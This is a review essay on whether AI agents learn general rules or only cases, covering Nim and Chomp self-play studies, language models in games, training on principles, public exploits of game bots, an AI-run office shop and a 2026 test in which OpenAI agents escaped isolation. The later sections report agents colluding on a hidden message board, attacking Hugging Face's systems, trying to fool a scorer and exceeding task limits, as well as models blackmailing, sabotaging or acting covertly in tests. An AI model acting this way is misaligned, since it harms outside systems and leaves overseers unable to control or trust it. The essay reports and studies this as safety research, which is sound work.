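Taking two from the first pile loses in all six of the altered positions, and the same thing happens throughout Nim. A winning move leaves a nim-sum of zero. If one pile were a counter larger or smaller, the same move would leave a position that differs from a zero position in exactly one pile, so its nim-sum could not be zero. An agent that copied its answer from a position one counter away would always be wrong. Yet *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the strategy for any number of piles of any size in one line of a table: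 if the nim-sum is not zero, move to make it zero.

### Self-play in solved games

Because the nim-sum gives the right answer in every position, researchers can check everything a program learns about Nim. Zhou and Riis use Nim to distinguish two kinds of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an *expert* finds the best move in every position. If a game starts with one pile of two counters and a hundred piles of one, the first player wins by taking the pile of two, after which every move removes a single counter. A champion only has to know that opening move, but an expert has to tell whether the number of remaining counters is odd or even in any of more than 10^30 arrangements.

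Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program by self-play on games that started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The table shows how often its network correctly judged which player was winning.

| Piles | Possible positions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven piles, the network's preferred moves were also hardly better than random ones. But the program's rating against its earlier versions rose for most of the training in all three games, so it would have seemed to be improving steadily if judged by match results alone.

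Extra search did not reliably correct the network. In the five-pile game, the winning opening is to take the whole pile of 9, and the network gave this move a probability of 97.9%. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, however, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the 9, although only taking seven wins. After more than four million simulations, the search had almost never tried the right move. This position comes up only if the first player misses the winning opening, so a program that knows the opening gets little practice at it. In one six-pile position, the network favoured losing moves, but the search found the winning one after about 65,000 simulations.

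Zhou and Riis then replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. In the five-pile game, the table gave the right move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice as many as the network. A table cannot generalize, so its advantage suggests that the network was generalizing incorrectly from similar positions. But Nim with 50 piles of this kind has about 3 × 10^79 positions, far too many for a table.

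In another test, Zhou and Riis changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from her own piles. Taking a single counter is then always the best move, and the network learned this within ten rounds of training. They conclude that networks do poorly at Nim because *parity*, whether a number is odd or even, is hard for them to learn. But the new rules also made the game much easier in other ways, since the same kind of move is always best. Parity may therefore not have been the only obstacle. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero could never master Nim, and they did not try every kind of network.

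Showing a network the correct moves doesn't necessarily teach it the rule. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) reports that most networks trained to predict the best move in Nim stayed below 20% accuracy. The researchers had frozen everything except the input and output layers, which limited what the networks could learn.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) gave a self-play program correct moves while it was learning. They used Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which a solver can find the best move. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it with everything below and to the right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. As in Nim, every position has an invariant, a number that is zero exactly when the player to move is losing, so a winning player always moves to a position whose number is zero. But nobody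 knows a short formula for this number on most boards, so the solver has to calculate it by working through the positions that can follow.

Kong and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style agents, one plain and one with an *auxiliary signal*, an extra part of the training objective that pushed the network towards the solver's best moves. They had each agent play 60 games against itself in each setting and also tested it in randomly generated positions.

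| Game and agent | Moves matching the solver | Flawless games | Random positions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, plain | 61% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, with signal | 95% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, plain | 47% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, with signal | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four, plain | 79% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with signal | 85% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

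Kong and colleagues describe the plain agent's play as strong but not perfect. This seems generous for Chomp, where the agent missed the best move more than half the time on the larger board. With the auxiliary signal, the agent played the larger board flawlessly from the starting position but still chose wrongly in 6 of the 35 random positions. In Connect Four, the signal delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average, but the agent never played a flawless game.

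The network received the best moves in particular positions rather than the rule itself, so the experiment added better cases, and the improvement is evidence that correct answers matter. Self-play often provides wrong answers. The solver rated the player to move as lost in 814 positions that the plain Connect Four agent reached, but that player still won 117 of them because the other side failed to take advantage. The network learned from those results that the positions were good. More games of the same quality would include more such errors, and a solver that could correct them becomes impractical on larger boards.

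Plain self-play did much better at Chomp on square boards, where the first player has a short winning strategy. She takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, leaving two equal arms, and then copies each of her opponent's moves on the other arm. In Kong and colleagues' example games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the plain agent made a correct move whenever it could win.

### Language models and rules they have read about

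Language models have probably read Nim's rule many times, so they may not need to discover it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models in solved games. The Nim games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have a nim-sum of zero, so the second player can always win. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all 50 of their games as second player against a perfect opponent.

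The same three models won none of 30 Connect Four games against a search program that sometimes made mistakes. On average, they lost after about ten moves of their own. Rada and Lisý suggest that current models may be better at applying a known symbolic rule than at reasoning about threats and blocks on a board. Connect Four is also much larger than Nim, so the difference in results between the two games cannot show whether this explanation is right.

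Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and win with three that add up to 15. The two games are identical because the numbers can be arranged in a 3×3 square whose lines are exactly the winning sets. In this version and several others, most models played about as well as before, and they often named the original game in their reasoning. A position can look unfamiliar and still be easy for a model that recognises its structure.

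One experiment compared past cases with rules drawn from the same cases. GPT-5 nano, a small model, played tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, so a draw was the best possible result. When it could look up the moves it had made in similar positions during practice games, with notes on whether each had been good, it drew 82.6% of its test games. When the program also condensed the notes into a short list of general rules, it drew 86.8%. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and tic-tac-toe has few positions, so the result may not carry over to games where looking up a similar case is harder.

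### Training on principles and reasons

Principles of conduct are harder to test than Nim's rule because no formula gives the right answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles against *covert actions* before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

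Some failures remained, and further probing uncovered more. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be facing a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests. The rates compare each model before and after the whole training, so they cannot show whether examples of good behaviour without the principles would have worked as well.

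Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then gave copies of the model different extra training. The table shows how often the models took the harmful action.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
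|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning about values | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The model already did the right thing in every example of resisting temptation, so correct actions alone were not enough. The examples with reasoning came from a model that was given extra instructions, such as to be transparent and follow established rules. These instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, so the benefit might not come only from the reasons.

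The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, did as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they resembled the test less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

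Training close to the test also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was. It had trained on situations like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. Anthropic designed these tests and ran them on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

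*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied how far the effects of training on a set of examples reach. It focused on harmful training, since models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples can misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on each test prompt with its activity on the training examples, both recorded before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings, the more the activity differed, the less fine-tuning affected the model's response to the prompt. This is evidence of a limit on what adding cases can do. The advice result would fit this pattern if advising someone about a dilemma and facing one produce similar activity inside the model, however different the conversations look.

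### What varied cases contribute to a rule

The reply to the argument for teaching principles is that networks learn rules from varied cases. A model fine-tuned on small matrix games learned a method that partly worked on larger ones, and agents that practiced in many kitchens learned to cooperate in kitchens they had never seen. Practice with some written principles can also improve a model's ability to follow new ones.

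In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to draft an answer, criticise it against a set of principles and revise it if necessary. Each training prompt came with 8 to 15 principles, drawn at random from a list of 125, such as being friendly or presenting information in a way that suits the reader's age. There are more than a trillion possible sets of eight principles alone, so the models could not simply memorise how to satisfy each set.

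The tests used 16 principles that were absent from training. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which of two answers followed them better. It chose the trained models' answers over those of the original models, which were given the same principles as instructions, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. Human judges mostly agreed in a smaller sample. With principles from medicine and finance, the range was 51.5% to 90.5%.

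Clear violations of the new principles also became significantly less common in all five models but did not disappear. Only two of the models showed a significant reduction in both medicine and finance. Bell and colleagues therefore provide evidence for both sides. Training on varied principles taught something general, but it was less dependable in unfamiliar fields, as one would expect if coverage matters for principles as well as cases.

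Cases can also teach the wrong rule. Wu thinks Go networks learned a local rule for judging groups. If so, that is an example, and more games without rings would only reinforce it. The useful cases are those where the wrong and right rules give different answers. A developer who doesn't know which wrong rule the network has learned has to search for those cases, as the Go attackers did.

Stating the rule avoids that search only if somebody knows it. Nobody has a complete rule for Go or for negotiation, and even simple games can have awkward rules. In Kayles, players knock down one pin or two neighbouring pins from a row, and whoever knocks down the last one wins. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* notes that the numbers that determine the best move start repeating every 12 pins only beyond about 70 pins. A rule inferred from shorter rows could easily be wrong.

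The agent must also apply the rule correctly in rare situations. GPT-5 nano lost six of the 50 Nim games that it would have won by following the nim-sum. Most of the models in Foster's experiments needed a random-number tool to follow the probabilities he gave them. Principles of conduct add a further difficulty. Before a model can apply a principle against deceiving people, for example, it has to judge whether an action counts as deception. An opponent can look for situations that the model misjudges, just as she can look for positions that its training left out.

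An ordinary computer program can remove this weakness when the rule is exact. A few lines of code calculate the nim-sum correctly for any piles, so an agent that runs them and plays the resulting move cannot lose from a winning position in Nim.

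## Agents in public matches and live deployment

Most of the evidence so far comes from opponents, partners, levels and principles that researchers chose or generated. When a developer opens an agent to the public or deploys it, strangers choose the situations it faces, and they may try things that no designer imagined.

Public matches and live deployments lack controls, which makes it hard to tell why an agent failed. In Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues could retrain their agents to separate the effects of states missing from training from those of conflicting conventions, but nobody can rerun a public event that way. An agent that fails in public may never have practised the situation, or it may have had poor tools, vague instructions or a training reward that favoured the wrong response. Developers sometimes say which cause they suspect, usually without testing it.

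### OpenAI Five's open event

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. OpenAI Five controlled all five characters on its team. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they also randomised features such as the characters in each game and the items those characters bought, because human opponents would use a wide variety of strategies. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

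OpenAI then let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April. In 2017, visitors to a tournament had played more than 1,000 games against an earlier one-on-one bot, and some had found tricks that worked, such as luring the game's minor computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase. OpenAI attributed the bot's failures to missing coverage, explaining that situations very different from those it had seen could still confuse it. Before the 2019 event, OpenAI said it did not know how far the same was true of the new program.

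Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. OpenAI Five's wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them before play had properly begun. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games and that few teams won more than once. However, one team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all human wins. According to the gaming site ONE Esports, these wins came in a row and followed a consistent method. The team's players spread out across the map, avoided group fights and stopped the bot's soldiers from reaching their base. They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and quickly destroyed the Ancient once it was exposed.

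This method seems to have exploited a gap in training coverage. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and its training opponents were versions of itself, so it had probably had little practice against a team that refused to fight. But Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that although the program could still learn to deal with invisibility, further training would not change its scripted components. Hand-written rules decided, for example, the order in which its characters bought items. Brockman's remarks do not show how much each weakness contributed to the ten losses.

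Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots, although players had worked together to catalogue weaknesses. That is good evidence of what people can find by hand in four days, but a longer or automated search might have found more, as automated search did with KataGo.

At 45 minutes each, the event's 7,257 games come to about seven and a half months of play. The program trained on 180 years of play a day, according to GamesBeat, so the event was equivalent to about five minutes of training. Even so, players found a repeatable way to beat the program that ten months of training had not removed.

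### AlphaStar's public loss and anonymous matches

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which trained against a league of opponents, beat the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018. In January 2019, MaNa won a single live game against a new version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The earlier agents could observe all visible parts of the map at once.

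The Escapist describes a manoeuvre that MaNa repeated against AlphaStar. As AlphaStar's army advanced on his base, he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They were not a serious threat, but the whole army turned round and marched home. MaNa flew his units away as soon as it arrived, and the army had to set out again.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says of the match only that the losing agent was a prototype trained for just seven days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, lists three possible causes of the loss: the added difficulty of camera control, too little training, and weaknesses shared by all the agents from the start. He suspects the first two. The losing agent seemed worse than earlier ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its forces, perhaps because it could not look at two distant places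 at once.

Other evidence makes this explanation less certain. DeepMind's internal ratings placed the camera version almost level with the version without a camera, and both above MaNa and TLO. If lack of practice caused the loss, matches within the league had not revealed the problem. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* wrote that later agents on the public server made similar mistakes. The importance of the manoeuvre is also disputed. In a forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one participant recalled MaNa saying that it was not what won him the match. Fan comments about a single game cannot settle the cause.

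Korzekwa notes that MaNa and TLO faced a different agent in each of their eleven games, so neither could study one agent over several games. The public matches later in 2019 also limited what opponents could learn. Players on the European server could opt in to meeting AlphaStar, but it played anonymously, so most did not know when they were facing it. Scientific American reports that after 50 games, some players worked it out by noticing three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

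DeepMind entered agents from three stages of training in the matches. According to The Register (2019), the agent that had only imitated human games ranked in the top 16% of players, the midpoint agent in the top 0.5%, and the final agent in the top 0.15% on average. Further training, mostly against other programs, therefore greatly improved play against human strangers. The later agents had both trained longer and faced a wider range of opponents, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

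### A shop run by a language model

Outside games, people often deal with the same agent for weeks and can learn how to influence it. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, managed the stock and talked to customers through the office messaging system.

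Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, lost money, and that mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. One employee's light-hearted request for a cube had set off a trend of orders for "specialty metal items". In its account of the first phase, Anthropic counts Claudius's responsiveness to these requests among the things it did well, but the same willingness to do what customers asked also made it easy to talk into bad prices. The customers had found a policy that exploited the agent's way of adapting, much as the extorters did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

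Anthropic expected most of the failures to improve through changes to the set-up and rapid gains in general model intelligence, and does not attribute the losses to missing training situations. Both routes to improvement are plausible, since a language model is trained on a lot of text about shops and haggling but may still put pleasing a customer ahead of profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* similarly concludes that agents without strict guidelines often act too friendly and lack business sense.

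For the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models, gave Claudius software for customer records and stock, and added an agent to act as its chief executive. It also opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder attributes the profits to better software and more bureaucracy, but reports that Claudius could still be manipulated.

Anthropic made several changes together and kept adjusting the system throughout, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The changes did not include practice with more customers, although the newer models may have had more relevant training. Profit is also a poor measure of strategic robustness, since a shop can make money on ordinary sales while a few determined customers keep exploiting it.

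### Agents trading on behalf of colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, describes a one-week marketplace in which Claude agents represented employees of the San Francisco office on both sides of each deal. One question was whether stronger models would have an advantage. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a $100 budget. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style.

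Particle.news' *Anthropic's 'Project Deal' Proves Agent‑to‑Agent Commerce Works* reports that agents in Anthropic's marketplace closed 186 trades worth just over $4,000. The company ran four versions of the marketplace, including one in which every agent used Anthropic's most advanced model and the company honoured the deals. Stronger models got better prices and outcomes. Agents' starting instructions had little effect on whether a sale happened or at what price.

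Comparing several versions of one market provides more control than the other field cases. The comparison suggests differences in ability, but it does not show that the weaker agents had met fewer kinds of negotiation in training. The traders may also have been less varied than expected from 69 interviews. All the agents were Claude models, and if their instructions hardly changed the results, many may have negotiated similarly. As with cross-play scores, the results may therefore not carry over to real strangers. Colleagues trading items for about $22 on average also had little reason to deceive one another.

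### Test agents that acted on real systems

Live conditions can also differ from what the developer believes them to be. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents escaped and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models had reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks.

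Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and OpenAI's own technical report describe several gaps between the assumed situation and the real one:

- OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.
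- Many agents had an impossible task by accident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.
- The agents believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents spent much of their joint effort trying to fool something that did not exist.

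The test involved tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most about 6% of the total. At that scale, even an unlikely combination of circumstances can affect hundreds of agents.

OpenAI partly attributes the behaviour to situations missing from training. It says that agents working together in its typical training use a collaboration tool that OpenAI provides, so the message board took the models outside that distribution. It calls the incident an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

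But OpenAI also found close equivalents of this behaviour in its training records. In rare cases, agents had improvised channels to communicate when the collaboration tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system also became more common.

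One training task asked an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent went outside its intended limits to change the time and received a positive reward. Training therefore included tasks that were impossible by the intended means, and taught the wrong response to them. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says it is difficult to ensure every problem in such large training runs can be solved as intended. More cases like this would have widened coverage but made the behaviour worse.

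Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or set out to confirm OpenAI's report, so the explanation based on training rewards is OpenAI's own. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier.

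Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, before the attack, and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

Afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack out-of-scope systems in the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product instead of the lighter research set-up. This comparison was closer to a controlled experiment than the incident was, and it changed the agent's surroundings without further training. It does not show how the model would behave in a different unplanned situation. Adding impossible tasks to training might also help if agents are rewarded for stopping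 and reporting the problem.
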